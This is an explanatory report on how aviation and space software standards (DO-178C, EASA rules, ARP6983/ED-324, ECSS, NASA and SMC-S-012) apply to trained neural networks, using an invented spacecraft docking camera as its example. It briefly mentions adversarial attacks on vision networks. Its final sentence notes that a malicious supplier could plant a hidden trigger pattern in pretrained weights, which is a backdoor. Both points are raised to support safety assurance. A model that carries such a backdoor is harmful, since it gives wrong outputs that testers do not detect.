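# Safety cases and aerospace software standards for machine-learning components

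## Why standards written for ordinary software do not fit trained networks

Aerospace software assurance is the practice of showing, with documented evidence, that the software in an aircraft or spacecraft does its job without creating unacceptable danger. A regulator or customer examines that evidence before accepting the vehicle. In civil aviation, the central document for software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center has a separate software standard, SMC-S-012, last issued in January 2015. Both rest on the premise that people write code to meet stated requirements. A machine-learning component instead gets its behaviour from training on data, so some of the evidence these standards require either does not exist for it or proves much less than it would for ordinary software.

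### How ordinary software earns acceptance

Safety assessment starts from hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm. In civil aviation, as *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes, safety engineers list the ways each aircraft function can fail, classify each failure by its effect, and set a maximum probability per flight hour for it. The severity of the failure also determines a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure may be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The DAL determines how much work the developers must do and record, and DO-178C sets no objectives for level E.

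Engineers then refine the requirements until a programmer can write code from them. Suppose that a spacecraft must back away from any approach that is too fast. A high-level requirement might be to command an abort when the distance is below 5 m and the closing speed is above 5 cm a second. A low-level requirement specifies the variables, their units and how often the program compares them. A programmer implements this as an "if" statement, which a reviewer can trace to its requirement. Bidirectional traceability means recording these links so that people can follow them from each requirement down to design, code and tests, and back up again. Reviewers can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

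Reviews and tests check each step. Verification checks that the product meets its specified requirements, and validation checks that a product that meets them serves its intended use. An abort function could pass verification and still fail validation if 5 m turned out to be too late to stop.

Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. The simplest measure, statement coverage, counts the lines run. A stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can independently change the outcome. Three tests are enough for the abort rule, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. If the requirement-based tests do not run a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Coverage therefore helps testers check for unintended behaviour and decide when to stop testing.

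### Meeting a standard and making an argument

A developer can show that a system is safe by complying with a standard and producing evidence for every item it requires. In DO-178C, the required items are objectives, and a developer may replace the suggested activities with others if the regulator agrees. Alternatively, a developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) describes safety cases as common practice in the nuclear, defence and rail sectors, and as a departure from certification by predefined objectives and processes.

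Like a safety case, DO-178C rests on an argument, but it leaves that argument implicit. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The argument concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. At level D, the lowest level with any objectives, two premises support this conclusion: the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. The argument is therefore about correctness, and it supports a claim of safety only on the assumption that a separate safety process has supplied the right system requirements.

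Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasoning that connects the objectives to the conclusions. In many places they found none, either in DO-178C or in its companion volume of explanations. Engineers who build ordinary software can work without that reasoning because they can meet the objectives as written. But a developer who cannot meet an objective has to know what it was for in order to offer a substitute.

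This is a good reason to combine a safety case with a software standard when a system contains a trained network. The safety case presents the overall argument, and compliance with the standard serves as evidence wherever the standard fits. But the argument cannot replace the record-keeping that the standard requires. Without configuration control, for example, nobody can show that the software installed on the aircraft is the same software that passed the tests.

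### How a vision network is made

The rest of this report uses a docking camera as its running example. The camera and its numbers are invented. A servicing spacecraft approaches a satellite from 20 m to 2 m over 10 minutes, at an average of 3 cm a second. Its camera takes 10 images a second, or 6,000 in total, and a neural network estimates the distance from each one. Ordinary guidance software then steers using these estimates. The hazard is closing on the satellite while misjudging the distance. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 dockings may end in a collision caused by a wrong distance estimate.

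To build the network, engineers collect images, real or computer-generated, and attach to each a label, here the true distance when the camera took the picture. They choose an architecture: how many layers of arithmetic the network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The architecture leaves open a large set of numbers called weights, often millions of them, which multiply the pixel values and the intermediate results. Training sets the weights. Write f(x, w) for the distance that a network with weights w computes from image x, and d for the label. A common measure of error over N training images is the mean squared error:

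L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − dᵢ)²

Training usually starts from random weights. A program computes the network's error on a small batch of images, uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses the value of any single weight. Engineers then freeze the weights and load them onto the flight computer with the inference code, a fairly short program that carries out the layers' arithmetic on each new image.

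Machine-learning and aerospace engineers use the word "validation" for unrelated things, which causes trouble in meetings. To machine-learning engineers, "validation data" means images that they hold back from training and use to adjust its settings.

### Which links break

The aviation industry jointly set out the problem in 2021. EUROCAE had created a working group on AI in 2019, joint with a committee of the standards body SAE International. The slides *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) report that it had grown to more than 500 engineers and researchers, including representatives of the FAA, NASA and the FAA's European counterpart, EASA. The group compared existing standards with the way people develop machine learning and published a statement of concerns in spring 2021 in two editions: SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988,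 2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). In its roadmap, the group promised a first standard for 2022, but the work took longer. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* later described a seventh draft that was open for comment.

Accounts of the statement's conclusion differ in strength. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, wrote that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics makers, wrote in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The narrower wording is more useful to a developer,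 who needs to know at which points the traditional methods fail. They still work on the inference code, which is ordinary software.

Requirements for a trained network are hard to trace to code. Suppose a docking system must estimate distance to within 5% of the true value between 5 m and 2 m. The code that implements this requirement consists of loops that multiply and add, and much the same loops could tell cats from dogs with other weights. Everything specific to docking is in the weights, which people cannot interpret, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, so there is little for a direct trace link to connect to. Luettig and colleagues suggest tracing requirements to data instead. In their approach, the requirement leads to requirements on the dataset, and the dataset itself replaces the low-level requirements. They concede that this leaves a gap between the requirements and the network's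 behavior.

**Data as specification.** *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, puts the same idea more strongly. In ordinary design, each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, according to the report, the training examples are the specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an image of every situation. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that the output for an input between training examples should lie between their labels. No requirement guarantees this, and for some learning algorithms it is hard to achieve.

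Treating data as the specification also becomes awkward when the dataset is wrong. If the instrument that supplied the docking camera's labels read 10 cm too long, the trained network would reproduce the error, and a test against labels from the same instrument would not reveal it. Engineers can call the data wrong only if a requirement exists independently of it, so the written requirement has to stay, even though no code implements it directly. A network can also learn to rely on the wrong feature when the labels are correct. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A docking network could similarly rely on the brightness of the Earth behind the satellite, if that brightness happened to vary with distance in the training images.

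Then there is the question of what training optimises. L is an average, and an average is forgiving of rare failures. In the formula above, a 1 m error on one image in a thousand adds exactly as much as an error of about 3 cm on every image. Near the end of a docking the two are not remotely equivalent. The National Academies concluded that current components fall short of safety-critical standards for this kind of reason: they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. (Operating conditions are the stated range of situations in which the component must work; the technical name is operational design domain, or ODD.)

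**Code coverage.** In the abort function, an untested case shows up as a condition that no test has exercised. A network has hardly any such conditions. Every image passes through every layer, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. One picture of the satellite at 12 m would be enough, yet the tester would learn almost nothing about how the network behaves at 3 m. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead of executed lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that studies have shown this does not cover behaviour the way line counts do for ordinary code. The developer therefore loses both a way to search for unintended behaviour and a rule for when to stop testing. When Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024, how much testing is enough for a network was still an open question.

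A network's output may change sharply after a change in the image that a person would barely notice, and no document lists where this happens. The output of ordinary code can jump too, but at thresholds that somebody wrote down and a tester can look up. People who search for such image changes on purpose, in what are called adversarial attacks, find them readily, and some have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best networks on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to these attacks, had not got much beyond 70% accuracy. That figure comes from images altered to cause errors, and nobody is likely to alter the satellite's appearance in this way, so it does not predict how often the docking camera would fail. It does undermine the inference that a network which is right on one image will be right on a nearly identical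 one, a kind of inference that testers of ordinary software make all the time. Mathematical proof could partly restore that inference, but the report found that the available methods cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

Larger differences between training and use, known as distribution shift, seem likely to cause more problems in practice, at least for a spacecraft. Real pictures of a particular satellite at 3 m are scarce, so a developer would probably train mostly on computer-generated ones, and a network that performs well on rendered sunlight may do worse on real sunlight. Moving the network to the flight computer can add further discrepancies, since training runs on powerful machines with software that may be unsuitable for a small embedded processor.

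**Wrong answers without human error.** This mismatch gets less attention than the others but may be the most fundamental. ARP4761A, the aviation guideline for safety assessment, defines an error as an omitted or incorrect action by a person, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Ordinary software does not wear out, so if it misbehaves, somebody made such an error, and assurance consists of looking for it. A trained network can give a wrong answer even if everyone did their work properly. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement to recognise an object with 98% probability. A network can meet this requirement and still be wrong 2% of the time, so somebody must show that these wrong answers, on data nobody has yet seen, will not endanger the system. If conditions drift after deployment, wrong answers can become more frequent with no change to the software.

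Aviation has some experience with equipment that is accurate only most of the time. Luettig and colleagues note that, for one class of use, satellite navigation must be accurate to 0.124 nautical miles with 95% probability. But engineers can use the physics of satellite positioning to model some of its errors mathematically. For a trained network, Luettig and colleagues say it is an open research question how to calculate a reliability figure that a safety assessment could use.

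Some machine-learning systems can nonetheless be compatible with existing assurance processes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites demonstrations of this up to DAL C in selected applications, including runway sign classification. The demonstrations do not cover levels A and B, where failures have the worst consequences.

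## Which rules apply to a machine-learning component in aviation and space

Most of the new aviation rules for machine learning stop at Level C, as the demonstrations do. In December 2026 those rules were still drafts, and space had little beyond guidance. A team that builds a network therefore has to find out which older rules still apply, and whose agreement it needs on everything those rules don't settle.

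The documents differ in how binding they are. Unlike a regulation, DO-178C is not legally binding, but the FAA and EASA both accept it as a way of showing compliance, so in practice few developers of aircraft software can ignore it. The draft standard described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, is meant to gain the same standing for machine learning. In space projects, requirements become binding mostly through contracts. NASA (2022) applies its software requirements to a contractor only as far as the contract specifies. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), from the body that maintains common standards for European space projects, is guidance.

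This was the position in early December 2026:

| Document | Scope | Force | Learning techniques | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C, ARP4754 | Aircraft software; aircraft and their systems | Standards that regulators accept | No provisions for learning | In use |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Assurance, human factors and ethics for AI at Levels 1 and 2 | None yet | Supervised, unsupervised | Comments closed March 2026 |
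| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, which EASA applies project by project | Mainly supervised | Published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI in many sectors | Law, but it reaches aviation through aviation rules | AI in general | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
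| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aircraft and air traffic equipment, up to DAL C | None yet | Supervised, with training finished before use | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| FAA issue papers | One project at a time | Agreement between FAA and applicant | Models that stay fixed in service | In use |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | European space projects, except criticality category A | Guidance | Supervised, unsupervised | Published November 2024 |
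| NASA NPR 7150.2D | NASA software of all classes | Binding within NASA, by contract outside it | No chapter on machine learning | Expires March 2027 |
| SMC-S-012 | US military space software | By contract | No provisions for learning | Last issued January 2015 |

Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples, as with the docking camera. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. Symbolic AI follows rules that people have written.

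### What the existing aviation standards still require

ARP4754, an SAE guideline now in revision B, covers the level above software. Engineers first assess how each aircraft function could fail. They then divide the functions among systems and then among items, which are single pieces of software or hardware, each with its own DAL. The engineers must show that the requirements they pass down are correct and complete, and after integration they must verify the system against them. DO-178C relies on this separate safety process for its requirements.

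All of this work is still necessary with a neural network. For example, someone has to decide what happens if a landing camera gives the wrong distance, and how often that may happen. DO-178C still applies to the inference code, and DO-254, its hardware counterpart, applies to the electronics. The gap is at the step between them and the system level, where an engineer would normally refine a system requirement into something a programmer can implement.

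### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI collects and analyses information automatically, with no user interacting and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** the AI helps a person to take in information or to decide.
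- **Level 2:** the AI decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- **Level 3:** the AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, also gives the sublevels. The most important division is within Level 3, where people can override the AI's decisions at 3A but not at 3B.

The same network can fall at different levels depending on how it is used. If a docking camera flew on an aircraft and a pilot read its estimate off a display, the network would be Level 1. If the estimate fed the guidance software, the network would be Level 2 with an operator watching and ready to abort, and Level 3 with nobody watching. The level is separate from the DAL, and a team needs both.

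EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 (a Notice of Proposed Amendment), on 10 November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. In comments to Halldale, EASA said it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not let them keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain offline and introduce each new model through a documented change process. They would also have to define the operating conditions, show that their training, validation and test data represent those conditions, keep the datasets independent, and watch for deviations in service.

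The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every vision network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's existing guidance instead calls for additional safety measures when a model's logic cannot be fully understood. This approach seems more useful, provided the additional measures do not depend on the same network.

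These proposed rules are general. A second proposal is meant to connect them to the regulations for each part of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, wrote that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the first proposal and that the second was still to come. EASA seems not to have announced the second proposal by early December. One reason may be the amount of work involved, since EASA listed regulations it may have to amend on subjects as varied as aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, drone airspace and ground handling.

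Until there are rules, most of the detail is in EASA's Concept Papers. The latest final version, Issue 2, dates from March 2024. Its central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and works on new data. The paper divides this work into numbered objectives, such as LM-04, which calls for quantified bounds on how well the model's performance carries over to new data.

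A Concept Paper is not binding by itself. EASA makes its objectives binding by writing them into a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that the normal specifications do not cover adequately. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* illustrates the reasoning. It identifies two paragraphs in the specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning and builds on EASA's framework to fill the gap. Under the special-condition approach, Bezzecchi and colleagues report, EASA will at first accept only supervised learning done offline, and no machine-learning items at DAL A or B.

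Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. EASA released it in June, with comments due by 12 August, and in early December was still offering the proposed version for download, with no final issue. The paper does not offer to approve such systems. EASA calls it a "vector of exploration", and the proposed rules themselves stop at Level 2.

### What the EU AI Act changes

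A delay to the EU AI Act does not necessarily delay aviation's rules, even though EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Aviation is among the sectors where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The high-risk requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The July amendment added this duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

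Neither date is therefore a deadline for aircraft manufacturers. Their deadline depends on when the aviation rules take effect, and nobody has set that date. The postponement probably helps EASA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency had worried that the joint industry standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking.

### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard with two document numbers. The committee's slides of August 2025 describe its seventh draft, so details may have changed. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic equipment, but not information security or human factors. Developers must still do the functional hazard assessment first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above DAL C.

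Its main new concept is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat these as a single unit for assurance. For the docking camera, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops and scales each image, because a fault in the cropping could ruin the estimate even if the network worked perfectly. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of one program.

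The standard surrounds this unit with a development life cycle. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. The new life cycle adds a second V, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its processes, which for the docking camera would run roughly as follows:

1. The team takes the requirements that the system level assigns to the constituent, such as the permitted distance error, and defines the constituent's architecture.
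2. It sets quality criteria for the images and labels, collects and prepares them, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. It builds, trains and optimises the network.
4. It checks that the requirements were correct and complete, and that the datasets, the data processing and the trained network meet them.
5. It implements the network on the flight computer under DO-178C and DO-254, and shows that the installed version still performs as the trained one did.

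The last step spans more than one standard. Testing each software or hardware item separately cannot show that the installed network matches the trained one, so the team has to compare the two after integration.

The committee holds in its slides that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Even a well-made network is sometimes wrong, but it can still be correct in this sense if "correct" means that its errors stay within an agreed limit. The committee also equates safety with performance at thresholds, which fits this reading. The choice of limit then matters a great deal. For the docking camera, the tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to whole dockings of 6,000 images each, so it cannot simply be used as the error rate per image.

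The timetable has slipped repeatedly since the original target of 2022. The ECSS handbook, published in late 2024, still listed the target as 2023. In August 2025 the target was June 2026, with some 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to work through. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and shows a meeting on 7 December. It gives June 2027 as the date for the supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning. Even if the standard appears on time, its first users will be without the worked use cases for six months.

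### The FAA's position

Unlike EASA, which began with a framework, the FAA began with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave the most recent detailed account of the FAA's position in 2025. The agency keeps applicants within the existing certification process and settles anything new in an issue paper, which records how one project will show compliance. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and the FAA's first approvals will be for learned AI.

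The leading example is a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance. The function is at DAL D, and the FAA did not relax the assurance work even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

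It is an encouraging precedent for vision, but a limited one because the pilot can reject a bad recommendation. The network also replaces an existing algorithm, which presumably gives testers a reference answer for any input they choose. A camera network has no such reference, so someone has to measure the true distance for every real test image.

The FAA has a specific objection to ARP6983, which is that it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry it has described the characteristics it wants applicants to write requirements for and then demonstrate. They are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. (The FAA has also funded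 a study of a network for runway alignment, which belongs with the discussion of safety arguments.)

The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than everyday usage does, as the output for inputs outside the operating conditions. A docking network that relied on the brightness of the Earth would be misbehaving within those conditions, so under this scheme the fault would have to show up as expected error or sensitivity.

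The two agencies' approaches overlap. Although EASA emphasizes process and the FAA emphasizes the product, EASA also wants measured performance, and the FAA asked Collins how it had collected its data. A sensible team would prepare both kinds of evidence, because each can miss problems that the other reveals. A network can be inaccurate even if its data collection and training were perfectly documented. Tests of the finished network would not reveal the 10 cm labelling error from the earlier example if the test labels came from the same faulty instrument.

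### Space: the ECSS handbook and NASA's requirements

In a European project, the docking camera's software would normally come under two ECSS standards, ECSS-E-ST-40 for software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 for software product assurance. Aircraft rules do not govern the camera. ECSS-E-HB-40-02A supplements the two standards with guidelines on preparing data, training and testing a model, and placing it in a "safety cage", an architecture that limits the harm from a wrong output.

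ECSS-Q-ST-80 specifies software quality through ten characteristics, including functionality, reliability, maintainability and portability. These work well for software that follows written rules, including symbolic AI, because people can inspect and test the code. ECSS finds functionality and reliability hard to apply to a trained model, and notes that none of the ten characteristics covers data quality. It therefore takes eight other properties from DEEL, a French-led research project. Some overlap with the existing characteristics, but others, such as data quality, explainability and robustness, are new.

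The handbook is less clear about how far the standards need to change. In one place it concludes that projects cannot verify machine learning for critical applications with the standard requirements. Elsewhere, citing an internal review, it suggests that the list of characteristics would apply to machine learning with minor updates. Both may be true, since amending a list of desirable properties is easier than producing evidence that a component has them. The handbook describes much of the work on producing that evidence as continuing research, and meanwhile leaves each project to define its own standards.

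The handbook also excludes category A, the most critical class of software. That could rule out the docking camera, depending on how the project classifies a collision. Losing two uncrewed spacecraft might not count as catastrophic, but debris that threatened a crewed station might, and then not even the handbook's guidance would apply.

NASA's software directive, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and sorts software into classes from A to F. An uncrewed servicing spacecraft would probably fall in class B, and a human-rated one in class A. The directive has chapters on safety-critical software, automatically generated code and bidirectional traceability, but none on machine learning. Its requirements still apply to a network because they cover software in general. A project that tailors a requirement, by not fully implementing it, must record its reasons and the risk in a requirements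 matrix. For a network, this matrix may be the most important document the team writes. NASA's software handbook also lists two topics on AI, one on engineering and one on assurance. The directive expires on 8 March 2027, so a new edition will probably come out before a project starting now flies.

### Choosing when no rule fits

The applicable rules depend first on who will accept the vehicle, because that party's regulations or contract define compliance. For the docking camera, these could be the ECSS standards, NPR 7150.2D or SMC-S-012, depending only on the customer. The team should then determine how severe a failure would be before it picks a guide for the machine-learning work, because severity limits which guides it can use. The training method narrows the choice further, since almost nothing in the table would cover a network that kept learning in orbit.

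The network cannot meet the remaining requirements as written. For each one, the team works out what the requirement was for, proposes other evidence that would serve the same purpose, and gets the customer or regulator to agree in writing. The team can draw proposals from the drafts, for example by offering ED-324's data management process in place of low-level requirements. It needs the agreement before it collects its images, because later tests cannot show how someone measured a label if nobody recorded it at the time.

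The most dangerous mistake is to choose the severity level to fit the available guide. If a standard stops at DAL C, a team may be tempted to classify the component as DAL C, perhaps by calling its output advisory. The Collins function is advisory because a pilot reads its output and decides what to do, whereas the docking camera sends its estimates straight to the guidance software ten times a second. Those estimates aren't advisory just because an operator could in theory intervene. If an honest classification shows that no current guide covers the network, the team has to change the design so that safety no longer depends on the network alone, for instance by adding an independent sensor that can stop the approach.

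If a contract cites the draft standard ED-324 without a draft number, the text may change before delivery, and the two sides can end up holding different versions. Some teams may also be tempted to run the inference code through DO-178C, pass every objective, and present the result as assurance of the network. The certificate would be accurate for the code, but the network's weights could still be wrong.

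## Applying SMC-S-012 to a vision network, clause by clause

Suppose the docking camera's customer is the US military and the contract cites SMC-S-012. The standard has no provisions for machine learning, so the team has to work out what each clause means for a trained network. Some clauses apply as written, while others make sense only if the team and the customer agree on how to interpret them. A few no longer serve their purpose, since a developer could follow them exactly and learn nothing about the network.

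### Origins and current status

SMC-S-012 is based on MIL-STD-498, a US Department of Defense software standard of December 1994. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research organisation that supports military space programmes, adapted it for space systems in 2004. The Air Force later adopted the corporation's text as its own standard, the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Software Development for Space Systems* (2008). The second and latest issue, the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Software Development* (2015), reprints a revision by Adams, Eslinger and colleagues (2015) at the same corporation. The standard grew from 83 pages to 192, partly because the revisers greatly expanded the testing requirements. They also split up every multi-part requirement and gave each part its own identifier, which makes tailoring easier because a contract can change one sentence without changing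 those around it.

Public documents do not clearly show whether new contracts still cite the standard. The Center became Space Systems Command in 2021. GlobalSpec's *Software Development for Space Systems* (2015), a catalogue entry, lists the 2015 issue as active and most current. This is weak evidence, because EverySpec's *Software Development for Space Systems* (2008), an entry in another catalogue, also shows "Active" for the issue that the 2015 one replaced. The Aerospace Corporation's *Program Software Planning Level 2 Tasks* instructs staff to check that requests for proposals include the standard, but it uses the standard's pre-2013 title and may itself date from before 2013.

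The documents that would settle the question are often not public. A statement of work is one place where a customer lists the standards that apply, but for the Space Development Agency's *Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture Tranche 3 Program Integration (T3PI) Solicitation*, with proposals due in January 2025, bidders could get it only on request. Space Systems Command now wants Agile methods for some of its mission-planning software, but this doesn't rule out SMC-S-012, which mandates no development method and recognises Agile as one option.

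No public contract from after 2021 seems to use the standard. Older programmes probably still use it, because a contract keeps its standards unless the parties change them. A team bidding for new work should look for it among the contract's compliance documents, and ask the customer if the list is unclear.

### How the standard binds a contractor

Once a contract cites SMC-S-012, the standard applies to the prime contractor and everyone else on the software team, including a small company that only trains the network. Compliance means carrying out the activities that remain after tailoring, and recording the results. "Shall" marks a mandatory requirement, and "should" marks a goal.

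The developer explains how it will do all this in a Software Development Plan. The standard leaves some definitions to the plan, so the developer can settle many questions of interpretation there. But even after the customer approves the plan, the developer must still meet its contractual requirements. If an interpretation contradicts a "shall", the developer and customer have to tailor the standard in the contract itself.

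Tailoring can delete, modify or add activities. The Space and Missile Systems Center set out its rules for tailoring in *Specifications and Standards (S&S)* (2015), an instruction it certified as current in February 2019. For each standard, the officials preparing a contract could leave it out, use it unchanged, tailor it, or replace it with the contractor's internal procedures, with existing data or plans, or with another standard. The Center's chief systems engineer had to approve the result, and tailoring of software or safety standards also had to go through the office responsible for that subject. A bidder could propose its own equivalent if it could prove that this kept the original's intent and rigour.

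Most of this work took place before contract award, and much of it before the final request for proposals. Space Systems Command may have changed the offices and steps since then, but the timing is still a good guide, so a developer who first raises the problem of neural networks after winning the contract is raising it late.

### Whether weights count as software

The standard defines software as programs, procedures and data "pertaining to the operation of a computer system", and gives configuration data as an example. The file of weights on the flight computer is therefore software, and all the clauses apply to it. Clause 5.7 lists filling data files with values as an implementation task, and this describes training fairly well.

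Training images are harder to classify because they never fly. The training scripts and the program that renders artificial images are easier, because the standard covers modelling and simulation software that a developer uses to satisfy or verify requirements. The images are at least "products", which the standard defines to include any information that the development process creates or incorporates. The team should first get the customer's agreement on how to classify the images, because their control, review and correction depend on it.

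Nearly everything in the standard applies as written to the inference code. For the trained network, the clauses sort as follows:

| Clause | Subject | For the trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2.3 | Bidirectional traceability | Needs an agreed reading, but the aim of showing that nothing extra is implemented loses its purpose |
| 4.2.4, Appendix B | Reused software | Applies as written to libraries; needs an agreed reading for pretrained weights |
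| 4.2.5 | Critical requirements | Applies as written |
| 4.2.7 | Recorded rationale | Applies as written |
| 5.7 | Unit testing | Loses its purpose |
| 5.9 | Qualification testing | Flight computer and independent testers apply as written; dry runs and repeated tests need an agreed reading |
| 5.14 | Configuration management | Applies as written |
| 5.15 | Reviews | Loses its purpose for the weights file; applies as written to scripts and plans |
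| 5.16 | Quality assurance | Applies as written |
| 5.17 | Corrective action | Needs an agreed reading |

### Traceability

Clause 4.2.3 gives five aims for trace links. The links should show that the developer has allocated, implemented and tested every requirement, and that the software implements no extra ones. They should also help people judge the effects of a proposed change, judge the effects of a problem, and maintain the software.

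Part of this works for a network. A developer can trace a test to the requirement for 5% accuracy between 5 m and 2 m. Requirements on the training data, such as a minimum number of images for each metre of distance, fit the standard's category of derived requirements. These come from design decisions, and the developer must trace them to the record of those decisions.

The standard first becomes hard to apply where the developer must link each software unit to the source files that implement it. For the network, this is a single link from one unit to one file of weights. The link is correct and easy to record, but every requirement on the network leads to that same file. Because the requirements share one file, it is also harder to judge the effect of changing one of them. If the customer tightens the accuracy requirement below 5 m, the team retrains the network, and its estimates at 15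 m may change too. A later section describes more useful links through the data and the training runs.

Tracing cannot show that a network implements nothing extra. Reviewers of ordinary code look for lines that no requirement calls for, but a network's weights have no lines to check in this way. If a network learned to use the Earth's brightness as a cue for distance, which nobody asked for, its trace links would look the same as those of a network that had not. The contract should state this limitation, because otherwise somebody will eventually present a complete trace table as evidence that the network has no unintended behaviour.

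### Reused software and pretrained weights

A team can download a network that someone else has trained, often on a large collection of everyday photographs, and continue training it on the team's own images instead of starting from random weights. This usually reduces the number of new images needed, which is useful when real images of a satellite are scarce.

The standard doesn't mention pretrained weights, but they fit its definition of reusable software, which is software developed for one use that also has other uses. Even publicly downloadable weights don't meet its definition of open-source software, which requires human-readable source code. This makes little practical difference, because clause 4.2.4 requires the developer to evaluate all reusable software against at least the criteria in Appendix B.

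Some of the appendix's 19 criteria, such as the licence terms and the supplier's prospects, are easy to apply to weights. Others are awkward to apply. The developer has to consider whether the documentation and source files are complete (for weights, these would be the original images and training scripts), how easily it could find and isolate a fault, and whether it could remove features it doesn't need. A supplier who publishes only the weights does badly on all of these. However, the clause doesn't require a product to do well on every criterion, and a project may decide how much each one counts.

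Appendix B also strongly discourages projects from modifying commercial software, or open-source software that they manage in the same way. Continuing to train a network from downloaded weights can change every one of them. The warning presumably exists because a project that changes a supplier's product can no longer rely on the supplier to maintain it. Downloaded weights often come without such support, so a team can reasonably ask for an exception.

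The hardest requirement is that the developer either remove functions the project doesn't want or demonstrate that they have no impact on the software or system. This is manageable for an open-source inference library. The library may support hundreds of layer types when the docking network uses a dozen, but the team can compile it without the unused ones or show that nothing calls them.

It's much less clear what the unwanted functions of a pretrained network are. If the original network named breeds of dog, the team can delete the final layer that produced the names. But the earlier layers still detect patterns learned from the photographs, and nobody can write a complete list of those patterns. The network might respond strongly to lettering, for example, and the satellite has lettering on its side. A malicious supplier could also train the network to give wrong answers whenever a particular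 visual pattern appears, and testers who don't know the pattern would be unlikely to discover the problem.

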